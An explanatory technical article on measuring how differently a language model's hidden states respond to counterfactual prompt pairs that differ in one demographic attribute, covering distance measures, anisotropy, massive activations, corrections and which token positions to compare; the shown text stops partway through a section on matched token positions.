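# Measuring how differently a language model processes two prompts that differ in one attribute

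## Counterfactual prompts, hidden states and what a distance between them should show

A counterfactual pair is two prompts designed to differ in only one attribute, such as the race or gender that a name suggests. Researchers and auditors use these pairs to find out whether a large language model treats people differently because of that attribute. They run both prompts through the model and compare the answers. Some also compare the vectors of numbers the model computes internally, or the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Internal divergence is the general name for any measure of how much the two runs differ in those vectors or that reasoning.

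Experiments that vary one attribute and compare the outcomes are older than language models. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) starts from a 2004 field experiment on hiring, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applicants with White-associated names received roughly 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with Black-associated names. The same experiment is easy to run on a language model. Unlike with an employer, the auditor can also record every intermediate number in the model's computation if its weights are public.

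### One pair, followed through a model

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Each prompt tells the model that it is an expert underwriter, lists the applicant's name, credit score band, income, requested loan, loan-to-value ratio and county, and asks for a single letter, A to approve or B to deny. Within a pair, only the name changes, from one of 15 White-associated names to one of 15 Black-associated names. For example, one application might come from Emily and the other from Lakisha, each with an income of $90,000 and a request for $300,000. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" is the target edit, the change in wording that conveys the attribute under study.

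The model first splits each prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the Google model on which Tripathy and Buckmann did most of their work, has 48. Each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and information from the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and in a model of this size it is a few thousand numbers long. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 100 hidden states at each of the 48 layers, and the auditor has to choose which to compare.

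Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The opening instruction comes before the name, so its hidden states are the same in both runs, which can differ only from the name onward. Tripathy and Buckmann compared the hidden states at the last token because the model produces its decision there, and because information from the name, the income and the other details can all reach that position.

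After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A and B and took the one with the higher logit as the decision. They measured confidence as the logit of A minus the logit of B. Suppose this margin is 0.5 for Emily and 0.3 for Lakisha. The probability of approval is then 62% for Emily and 57% for Lakisha, so the model approves both mortgages. An auditor who only counts approvals would miss this gap of about five percentage points.

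### Why look inside at all

Output parity is the finding that a model's decisions do not differ detectably between groups. It applies to the prompts that the auditor tried and may not hold for others. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started from hiring tests in which several leading models, instructed not to discriminate, showed almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, the same models' interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black over White candidates and female over male candidates.

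An internal difference might reveal the risk of such a gap before anyone finds a prompt that produces it. Tripathy and Buckmann make this case for mortgages, where approval rates were nearly equal under the standard prompt but diverged after the instructions were reworded or after a small amount of further training aimed at producing a gap.

Some systems also use hidden states directly, without a written answer. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) notes that image search, content ranking and automated screening increasingly take a model's internal vectors as input. It also found outputs that contradicted the models' internals. For pictures of florists, nurses and preschool teachers whose gender was unclear, the vision-language models encoded the worker as female-associated, but some or most of them still answered "male" when forced to choose.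 An audit of outputs alone would have caught the skew towards men but missed the female association in the models' internals.

### Why an internal difference is not yet bias

A model must represent two names differently to address a letter to the right applicant. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for standard models that read text from left to right. Any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the model's random initial weights.

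The proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of parameters gives the two prompts different states. A further argument shows that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot move a model into the set where the distance is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same last-token state.

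The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but real models round them. Coarse rounding (quantization) can in principle make two hidden states identical, as can deliberately giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector. Neither exception helps an auditor much. The distance between Emily's hidden state and Lakisha's was guaranteed to be above zero before the experiment began. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result from hidden states to output probabilities, so in theory those will also differ, however slightly. Output parity can therefore only mean that the difference is too small to detect or to change decisions.

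A fair model might still represent race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) used prompts in which "black" and "white" could mean either colours or races, and had models describe their own internal vectors for the two words in plain language. A model gave 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race after it was trained to be safe and helpful. The paper argues that this lower awareness of race increased implicit bias, because a model that does not detect that race is involved cannot correct for it. In medicine, a patient's sex sometimes should change the answer, so *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether a model is sensitive to an attribute and leaves open whether it should be. Conversely, *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) warns that reducing bias in a model's representations does not guarantee fair results in the applications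 that use them.

### Two ways to measure a distance

Hidden states are lists of numbers, so ordinary geometry applies to them. Let u = (2, 2, 1) be the hidden state for the Emily prompt and v = (2, 1, 2) the one for the Lakisha prompt, using three coordinates instead of the several thousand in a real hidden state.

The Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, which here is √(0² + 1² + (−1)²) = √2, or about 1.41.

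Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two lengths. Here the sum is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and each vector has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Many papers report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, or about 0.11 here.

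Unlike the cosine, the Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the vectors. Doubling both vectors doubles the distance to 2.83 but leaves the cosine at 0.89. The cosine between u and its own double, (4, 4, 2), is 1, although the points are 3 units apart. A compromise is to divide the Euclidean distance by the average length of the two vectors, which gives 0.47 for both the original pair and the doubled pair. Tripathy and Buckmann report a raw distance, a normalised distance of this kind and a cosine.

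Cosine scores also make hidden states look more alike than they are. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than 50 similarity measures, that a similarity of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions whatever the input, makes high scores even more common.

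### Vectors, sets of vectors and texts

The example compares two single vectors, but an auditor with 1,500 pairs has two sets of vectors to compare. The simplest method is to compute the distance within each pair and average the 1,500 distances. Tripathy and Buckmann instead subtract within each pair, average the 1,500 differences into a single mean difference vector, and measure its length. Averaging before measuring length lets opposite shifts cancel. If one pair differs by (1, 0, 0) and another by (−1, 0, 0), the average distance is 1 but the mean difference vector is zero. The average distance includes everything that separates the members of a pair, such as quirks of particular names, while the mean difference vector keeps only what the pairs have in common.

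Another family of measures compares the two sets of prompts as wholes. The hidden states of all the Emily-type prompts go into one table, with a row per application, and those of the Lakisha-type prompts go into another. These measures then test whether applications that lie close together in one table also lie close together in the other. Most of the measures that Klabunde and colleagues survey take whole tables of this kind. Researchers developed them mainly to compare two different networks on the same inputs, whereas a bias audit compares one network on two versions of its inputs, so a measure that works well for the original purpose may not suit an audit.

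If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the auditor can compare the texts it writes for the two prompts without access to the weights. This comparison isn't geometric unless another model turns the texts into vectors. A model that picks its words partly at random will produce different texts even from the same prompt.

### Four requirements for a useful number

Whatever objects it compares, a measure of internal divergence should have a meaningful zero and a scale that is comparable across layers and models. It should be sensitive to changes that affect behaviour and insensitive to other changes.

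The zero point has to be the score expected if the attribute made no difference of its own, because the injectivity theorem rules out two different prompts producing identical hidden states. That score can depend on features of the model unrelated to the question. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares representations across models, reports that the similarity expected by chance varies with the network's width, meaning the number of coordinates in its vectors. Correcting for this and for a similar effect of depth removed much of the evidence that different models converge on one global representation, though a more local resemblance remained.

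Distances between hidden states need a common scale before they can be compared across layers. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a benchmark of language models that recommend films and games, reports distances that vary greatly with depth. On one film dataset, the average cosine distance between hidden states for prompts that differed in race rose from 0.0000879 at the shallowest layer sampled to 0.0741 at the deepest, a factor of more than 800. The paper takes this general pattern to mean that demographic differences become more pronounced in later layers, which may be right. However, Nikolaou and colleagues, who were not studying demographics, found that the smallest distances between last-token states also grew with depth in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They used a different model and a different measure, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it shows why each layer needs its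 own baseline before a rise in distance can be interpreted as a stronger signal about race. A plain average of the raw distances over all layers would reflect little besides the deepest ones.

A measure may lack sensitivity to behaviour even though any change in the output must have left some trace in the hidden states. Many measures deliberately ignore the order of the coordinates, because the numbering of a network's internal units is arbitrary. Klabunde and colleagues note that such a measure, if applied to outputs, treats a model that is certain of one answer as equivalent to a model that is certain of another. In the mortgage case, (1, 0) for certain approval and (0, 1) for certain denial would get a perfect similarity score.

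The last requirement is in tension with this one. Changing "Requested loan amount" to "Loan amount requested" moves the hidden states, though it should not affect an underwriter's decision. Euclidean distance registers every such movement, so it will seldom miss a relevant change entirely, but it cannot distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones. Klabunde and colleagues stress that similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations. Geometry alone does not show which part of a difference matters, so the auditor has to check the measure against the model's behavior.

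### The edit changes more than the attribute

Any edit that changes the attribute also changes other features of the text, although the argument so far has assumed that the two prompts differ only in the attribute. "Lakisha" differs from "Emily" in the race it suggests, but also in its spelling, its frequency in the training data, and possibly its number of tokens.

Nayeem and Rafiei measured how unevenly tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) split first names associated with different races. Among 7,469 fairly common first names, 47.2% of White-associated names were a single token for at least one of 12 tokenizers, against 17.6% of Black-associated names. Frequency and length explained part of the gap. With both held constant, the odds of this were still only 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for White-associated names. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), by Haozhe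 An and Rachel Rudinger, had already raised the issue for older models, sorting 5,748 names by race and by token count for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the number of tokens in a name affects a model's internal states. They paired names from the same racial and gender group, such as Emily (one token) and Emilee (two), and matched each pair on frequency, length and strength of demographic association. They then measured, at an intermediate layer, how strongly the model leaned towards favourable or unfavourable adjectives. In a lending task, the single-token names scored slightly higher on trustworthiness, by 0.051 on average across three models, although one of the three showed the opposite difference. Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that tokenization causes the gap, since they could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text. Whatever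 the cause, names that suggest the same race and gender produced an internal difference in this task, so an auditor cannot attribute all of the distance between Emily and Lakisha to race.

Grammar can force an edit to change more than one word. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of adding the honorific "Mr." to a sentence about a woman, which also requires changing "she" to "he", so the edit combines the effects of the honorific and the pronoun. Other signals of an attribute also convey further facts about the person. Karvonen and Marks signalled race through college affiliations (Howard and Morehouse versus Georgetown and Emory), and acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige, region and academic focus.

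Statisticians have met this problem outside computing. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop after a week and mothers who continue for months, with or without bottles and supplements. These versions may not have the same effect on a baby's weight. To speak of the effect of a treatment, one has to assume that all its versions lead to the same outcome, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. Yang and colleagues argue that counterfactual prompts routinely violate it. An attribute can reach the model only through some wording, and different wordings can have different effects, so every edit is a compound treatment that combines the attribute with the words used to express it. The question "What is the effect of gender on this model?" therefore has no single answer until someone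 specifies the wording.

They list three ways to handle an intervention whose versions differ in effect: narrow it until the versions no longer differ, repeat the test with many wordings and show that the result holds, or settle for an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third, comparing the target edit with placebo edits, which are changes of similar size that should not matter. This estimates the average effect of the particular wordings they tried, compared with rewording in general, and not the effect of gender as such.

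## Cosine and Euclidean distance, and why hidden states look alike by default

In many models, the geometry of the hidden states gives even unrelated prompts a cosine similarity close to 0.99. A score of 0.99 between the Emily prompt and the Lakisha prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model hardly distinguishes them.

### A shared vector pushes cosine similarity towards 1

Suppose every hidden state in a layer is the sum of two parts: a vector m that is the same for all prompts, and an individual part that depends on the prompt. The Emily state is then u = m + a and the Lakisha state is v = m + b. To keep the algebra short, let a and b have the same length r and lie at right angles to m. Write M for the length of m, and c for the cosine similarity between a and b. Then

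cos(u, v) = (M² + r²c) / (M² + r²).

With no shared vector (M = 0), the score is c. As M grows, the M² terms dominate and the score approaches 1, whatever the value of c. Two unrelated individual parts (c = 0) score 0.5 when M equals r, 0.9 when M is three times r, and 0.99 when M is ten times r. Even individual parts that point in opposite directions (c = −1) score 0.98 when M is ten times r.

The three-coordinate example from the previous section behaves the same way. The vectors (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) had a cosine similarity of 0.89. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of both gives (12, 2, 1) and (12, 1, 2). The difference between the two prompts' vectors is unchanged, but their cosine similarity rises to 148/149, or 0.993.

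### Anisotropy and the random-pair baseline

A set of vectors is isotropic if it has no preferred direction, in which case randomly chosen pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy, or departure from isotropy, as the average cosine similarity between randomly sampled words from different contexts. This random-pair baseline has to be estimated separately for each layer. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer.

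The baseline can reverse the meaning of a score. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose hidden states in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If random words average 0, the surrounding sentence has little effect on the word's hidden state, but if they average 0.99, it has a large effect, because the word's occurrences are less alike than random words are.

Current models also have a high baseline similarity between unrelated prompts. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared unrelated questions in ten models and found average similarities from 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models at about 0.87. Each question's vector was an average over its tokens, which itself tends to make vectors more alike, so the baseline for last-token states may differ.

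Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, found the same in three models trained on code. For CodeLlama, the random-pair cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the layer. They also computed the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. A value near 1 means one shared direction dominates. In the two-part model above, this ratio should equal the square root of the random-pair cosine, or 0.86 to 0.98 for CodeLlama. The measured range was 0.85 to 0.99, so the two-part model describes these hidden states rather well.

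### The same name swap in two models

Suppose an auditor runs the same counterfactual pairs through two models and gets these averages:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random-pair cosine, μ | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual cosine, s | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Raw cosine distance, 1 − s | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Distance between unrelated prompts, 1 − μ | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Share of that distance, (1 − s)/(1 − μ) | 10% | 5% |

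Relative to the distance between unrelated prompts, changing the name moves model A's hidden state twice as far as model B's. Unrelated prompts in model A are only 0.01 apart, and its counterfactual pair is 10% as far apart as that, compared with 5% for model B. In raw cosine distance, model B's pair is 20 times as far apart as model A's.

These percentages use cosine distance, which is proportional to the square of Euclidean distance for vectors of equal length. By Euclidean distance, the two prompts are 32% as far apart as unrelated ones in model A (the square root of 0.10) and 22% in model B. The models rank in the same order, but the name looks more important in both than it does by cosine distance.

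Park and colleagues express the same correction as a rescaled similarity, (s − μ)/(1 − μ), which is 0 for a typical random pair and 1 for identical directions. Here it is 0.90 for model A and 0.95 for model B. In the two-part model, it equals c, the similarity of the individual parts after removing the shared vector.

Ethayarajh only subtracted the baseline. A score of zero then marks the baseline in both models, but their scales still differ. Model A would score 0.009 and model B 0.38, mostly because model A's highest possible score is 0.01.

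Rescaling can involve dividing by a very small number, which magnifies small errors. If the auditor's estimate of μ is too low by 0.002, the correct share for model A is 12.5% instead of 10%, while the share for model B stays close to 5%. Park and colleagues plotted unscaled values when they compared layers, because rescaling can exaggerate layers whose baseline is close to 1. In one small model, Llama3.2-1B, the divisor was 0.0041. Rescaling also doesn't change the order of pairs within a layer, so it cannot help if the cosine depended on the wrong coordinates.

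### A few coordinates can supply most of the score

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes to a score. Coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|), where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors u and v. For (12, 2, 1) and (12, 1, 2), the first coordinate contributes 144/149 out of a total of 148/149, or 97% of the similarity.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, applied this decomposition to 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four language models. In two layers of XLNet, one of the four, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the expected similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

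A large coordinate distorts comparisons between pairs more when it varies widely from token to token, because it then determines which pairs look alike. If its value is 180 for every token, it raises all the scores by a similar amount, and the remaining coordinates still determine which pairs score higher. To test for this distortion, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. They explained under 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer and under 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer, so one coordinate had almost entirely determined which tokens counted as similar in those layers.

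They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly dominant effect on predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing them left the predictions almost unchanged, although they often mattered more than an average coordinate. Cosine scores for these two models therefore mostly reflected coordinates that had little effect on the output.

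### Very large activations in current models

Research since then has concentrated on massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition: a model has them if the largest value in its hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, unlike a dominant dimension that is large for every token. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama-2-7B they occur at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as the full stop, always in the same few coordinates.

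Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise in the Llama and Qwen families. Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it. One or two early steps add an enormous value, which persists because later contributions to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, another step cancels it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. An auditor will therefore see these values at full size in the middle layers but may miss them by looking only at the final layer.

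The 2021 finding that such coordinates hardly affect behaviour does not hold for all current models. Owen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero where they first appeared and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. On Wikipedia text, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 5.13 to almost 9,000. Falcon-2-11B's rose only from 4.91 to 5.28, and Gemma-3-12B's (a version of which Tripathy and Buckmann used for their mortgage audit) from 5.49 to 5.52. Replacing the values with their averages did almost no harm in nearly every test. Llama-2-7B therefore depends on the large value being present but makes little use of how it varies between texts.

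*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that, in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of the affected token keeps almost the same direction whatever the input. The auditor can learn little from that state about the difference between Emily and Lakisha, but it can still dominate an average over tokens. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that average similarities were about 1.000 for essentially any two words, even random ones, until its analysis excluded the first token. Comparing only the last tokens avoids most of this problem, provided they are not affected too.

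The size of the problem varies widely between models, so an auditor has to measure it. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Design changes can also reduce the largest values. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared versions of Pythia-410M, a small research model, with and without an added gate on the attention mechanism. The gate reduced the largest value from 17,536 to 378. In the small models tested in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a similar gate cut the average largest value by about half.

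### A property of the whole space or of a few dimensions

Ethayarajh concluded that hidden states occupy a narrow cone and that this anisotropy is inherent to representing words in context, or at least a by-product of it. Timkey and van Schijndel replied that the cone lies along one or a few axes, so anisotropy is an artefact of the cosine's sensitivity to outliers and not a property of the whole space. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) again treated anisotropy as a general property. It found anisotropy in almost all Transformers (the standard design for language models), including ones that process other kinds of data, and linked it to the way attention singles out particular tokens.

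The two positions can be reconciled, because a shared vector raises cosine similarity whether it is concentrated in one coordinate or spread across many. In the three-coordinate example, adding 10 to the first coordinate raised the similarity to 0.993. Adding 5.77 to each of the three coordinates, a shift of the same length, raises it to 0.994. In the second case, no coordinate contributes much more than a third of the score, so deleting one would not correct the inflated similarity. An auditor can decompose the score by coordinate to see which case applies to a given layer.

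The variation, at least, seems less concentrated in a single coordinate in recent models than in GPT-2. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most variable coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, and between 1% and 17% depending on the model. Parupudi (2026) reported a share of 41% for GPT-2 in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, using vectors for whole sentences instead of single tokens.

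Researchers also disagree about whether anisotropy harms the models themselves. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* how researchers first treated it as a defect because it degrades similarity comparisons. Later studies found that some of the evidence depended on unreliable measures, and that spreading vectors perfectly evenly can conflict with grouping similar items together. Concentrating information in a few directions may also help a model generalise.

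Changing the anisotropy of hidden states has had mixed effects on performance. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) trained models to be more or less isotropic and found that less isotropy improved performance on a broad range of tasks. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) cites studies in which reducing anisotropy improved sentence comparison and multilingual performance, and others in which it had no consistent benefit. Outlier dimensions may also be useful, since *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that they help models favour frequent tokens.

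An auditor does not need to settle this dispute, since a model can work well even if the raw cosines between its hidden states are uninformative. But the dispute matters when deciding which dimensions are safe to discard. If the model uses a dominant dimension, deleting it to improve the measurement could also delete part of the effect under study.

### Corrections, and what each can destroy

Rescaling changes the score and leaves the vectors alone. The other common corrections, apart from ranking, change the vectors first.

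Centring replaces each vector h with h − h̄, where h̄ is the average hidden state of a reference set. If the reference set is large and varied, this removes the shared vector. In Pythia-160m, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that centring reduced the average similarity between the centres of hidden-state clusters from 0.362 to 0.002. For the same reason, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) computed every similarity they report in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* after centring.

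The choice of reference set determines what centring removes. Centring on mortgage applications removes whatever all mortgage applications have in common, while centring on general text leaves that in. Both groups of prompts need the same centre. If an auditor centres the Emily-type prompts on their own average and the Lakisha-type prompts on theirs, the mean difference vector becomes zero, which removes the consistent effect the audit was meant to find.

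A very small reference set creates a different problem, because centring two vectors always makes them exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves the general rule that K vectors of equal length after centring have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1), however they were arranged before. An average near zero after centring a large set therefore follows from arithmetic and does not show that the model separates its inputs well.

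Centring does not correct coordinates that vary too much. Timkey and van Schijndel compared corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched people's ratings of word pairs. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still determined the differences between scores.

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's average and then divides by that coordinate's standard deviation, z = (h − h̄)/σ, so that every coordinate varies by the same amount. It was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison. After standardising, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones.

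However, standardising discards the relative sizes of the coordinates. Suppose that changing the name shifts one coordinate by 5 and another by 0.5, and that their standard deviations are 50 and 0.5. Before standardising, the first coordinate accounts for 99% of the squared distance. Afterwards the shifts are 0.1 and 1, and the second accounts for 99%. Standardising doesn't take into account which coordinates the model relies on for its decision, so it can also magnify noise in a coordinate that normally hardly moves.

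*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes another difficulty, which is that once standardising has removed the shared bias, cosines between high-dimensional vectors cluster near zero and become hard to tell apart. This matters most when comparing unrelated texts. The two prompts in a counterfactual pair share nearly all their words, so their cosine similarity will usually stay well above zero.

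Removing top components acts on directions instead of single coordinates. After centring, the auditor finds the principal components p₁, p₂ and so on, which are the unit-length directions of greatest variation, and subtracts the part of each vector that lies along the first D of them, which leaves h − h̄ − Σ((h − h̄)·pₖ)pₖ. In this method, known as all-but-the-top, D is usually about a hundredth of the number of coordinates.

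Parupudi tested removing the top directions on 19 models that turn text into vectors, using sentence pairs labeled for how closely their meanings match. Nine of the models were crowded, meaning that one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. For these, removing the top ten directions raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely changed the correlation, so the benefit depended on which directions were removed. In the ten models with well-spread vectors, removing the top directions lowered the correlation slightly, by 0.014, because those directions carried real information.

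The risk is greater in a bias audit. If the reference set consists of nearly identical applications that differ mainly in the name, a top component may be the direction that separates the two groups. Removing it would make the model look unaffected by race. Estimating the components from varied text unrelated to the audit lowers this risk but does not eliminate it.

Rank correlation needs no reference set. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlates the two lists of ranks (Spearman's ρ), so a coordinate of 180 counts only as the largest one. Parupudi found that rank correlation matched the labels better than cosine by 0.053 on the crowded models. Simpler measures that add up absolute differences instead of squared ones also beat cosine on those models, but by less. On the well-spread models, no alternative was usefully better than cosine.

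Rank correlation compares only the order of the coordinates, so it can miss a large change in one of them. The vectors (180, 3, 2, 1) and (90, 3, 2, 1) have a rank correlation of 1, even though the largest coordinate has halved. Rank correlation can also register many trivial changes, because many coordinates lie close to zero, where a tiny shift can change their order.

Most current language models probably need some correction by Parupudi's 1% threshold, since the average share in *Latent Performance Profiling* was 9%. However, one figure comes from vectors for whole sentences and the other from vectors for single tokens. These comparisons also judged corrections by how well they match human views of meaning, and a correction that makes synonyms look alike may not pick out the differences that change a mortgage decision.

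### Euclidean distance avoids the shared vector only

Centring leaves the difference between two vectors unchanged, because (u − h̄) − (v − h̄) = u − v, so the shared vector has no effect on Euclidean distance. In the three-coordinate example, the distance was √2 both before and after the shift. An auditor who reports Euclidean distances does not need to centre the vectors.

Dominant dimensions also affect Euclidean distance. It squares the difference in each coordinate, so a single coordinate that varies widely can outweigh thousands of others. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated their analysis with Euclidean distance and reached similar conclusions. Parupudi found that Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine on the crowded models, despite earlier reports that it could do better.

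Euclidean distance also depends on the length of the vectors, which tends to grow from layer to layer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this growth by supposing that each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. These vectors are at right angles on average, so their squared lengths add, and the expected squared length after L layers is L. The length is therefore about √L, which doubles between layers 12 and 48. Growth can be faster if the contributions point the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that early in training the length can grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

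This growth has little effect on the model's computation because, in the most common design, each layer first rescales its input to a standard length. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, each layer's computation therefore depends far more on the direction of the hidden state than on its length. Doubling both vectors in a pair doubles their Euclidean distance but leaves the next layer's rescaled inputs almost unchanged, so a rise in raw distances with depth may reflect only this growth.

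The normalised distance from the previous section divides by the average length of the two vectors. This removes the effect of this growth, but the shared vector m affects the result again because it is part of each vector's length. When the two vectors are equally long, the normalised distance equals √(2(1 − cos)), so it gives the same information as the cosine.

A better divisor is the average Euclidean distance between unrelated prompts in the same layer. The shared vector cancels out of both distances, and dividing them removes any growth that scales all distances equally. Dominant dimensions can still distort the ratio. If a coordinate varies widely between unrelated prompts but hardly moves when the name changes, it inflates the divisor and makes the effect of the name look small.

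## Choosing which token positions to compare

An auditor can compare the two prompts' hidden states at the edited word, at the last token before the answer, or at every pair of matching tokens. The auditor can also compare averages over each whole prompt. Averaging is the most common form of pooling, which means combining the hidden states of many tokens into one vector.

*Fair on the Surface?* repeated part of its film-recommendation audit with three of these choices and kept everything else the same. The prompts described the user as a woman or a man, or as Black or white. The average cosine distances in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

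| Hidden states compared | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Edited words, averaged | 0.0398 | 0.0846 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.0070 | 0.0030 |
| All tokens, averaged | 0.0000459 | 0.0000670 |

Changing the user's race moved the hidden states about twice as far as changing the user's gender at the edited words, but less than half as far at the last token. For both attributes, the correlation between internal distance and change in the recommendations was negative at the edited words and positive for the other two choices of position. A claim that a model is "more sensitive to race than to gender" therefore means little unless it specifies which token positions were compared.

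### The edited token

Distances are large at the edited words because words such as "woman" and "man" have different vectors even before the first layer. A distance there mostly reflects the change in the input. The hidden state at an edited word also doesn't depend on the tokens after it, so if the application gives the income later, this position cannot show how the model combined the income with the edited attribute.

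An attribute can also affect the output through words that don't mention it, and an auditor who looks only at explicitly gendered words would miss this effect. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) had OLMo-7B-Instruct write descriptions of patients with a given condition, and inserted activations from a prompt about a male patient at the last token of the condition's name, such as "sclerosis" in "multiple sclerosis". When it scaled these activations up by a factor of two or more, every description was of a man, and the other details hardly changed.

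### The last token before the answer

The last token is usually the same in both prompts, so its hidden states can differ only because information from the name has reached it. Tripathy and Buckmann used this position in their mortgage audit and found cosine similarities close to 1 in all layers. They suggest this is because the prompts share most of their tokens. A large shared vector would produce the same scores, and raw cosine similarity cannot distinguish the two explanations.

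The drawback is that the last token mostly reflects what comes next. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) used hidden states to find the step where an AI agent made its mistake. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, averaging over each step's tokens identified the right step 40% of the time, while using only the step's last token did so 25% of the time. In the mortgage audit, the decision comes next. If the auditor asks for a letter to the applicant instead, the next word may be "Dear", and the last token of the prompt may reveal little about how the two letters will differ.

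### Matched positions and names of unequal length

Comparing each token with its counterpart in the other prompt shows where a difference arises and how far it spreads. This requires pairing the tokens correctly, which is easy if both names have the same number of tokens.

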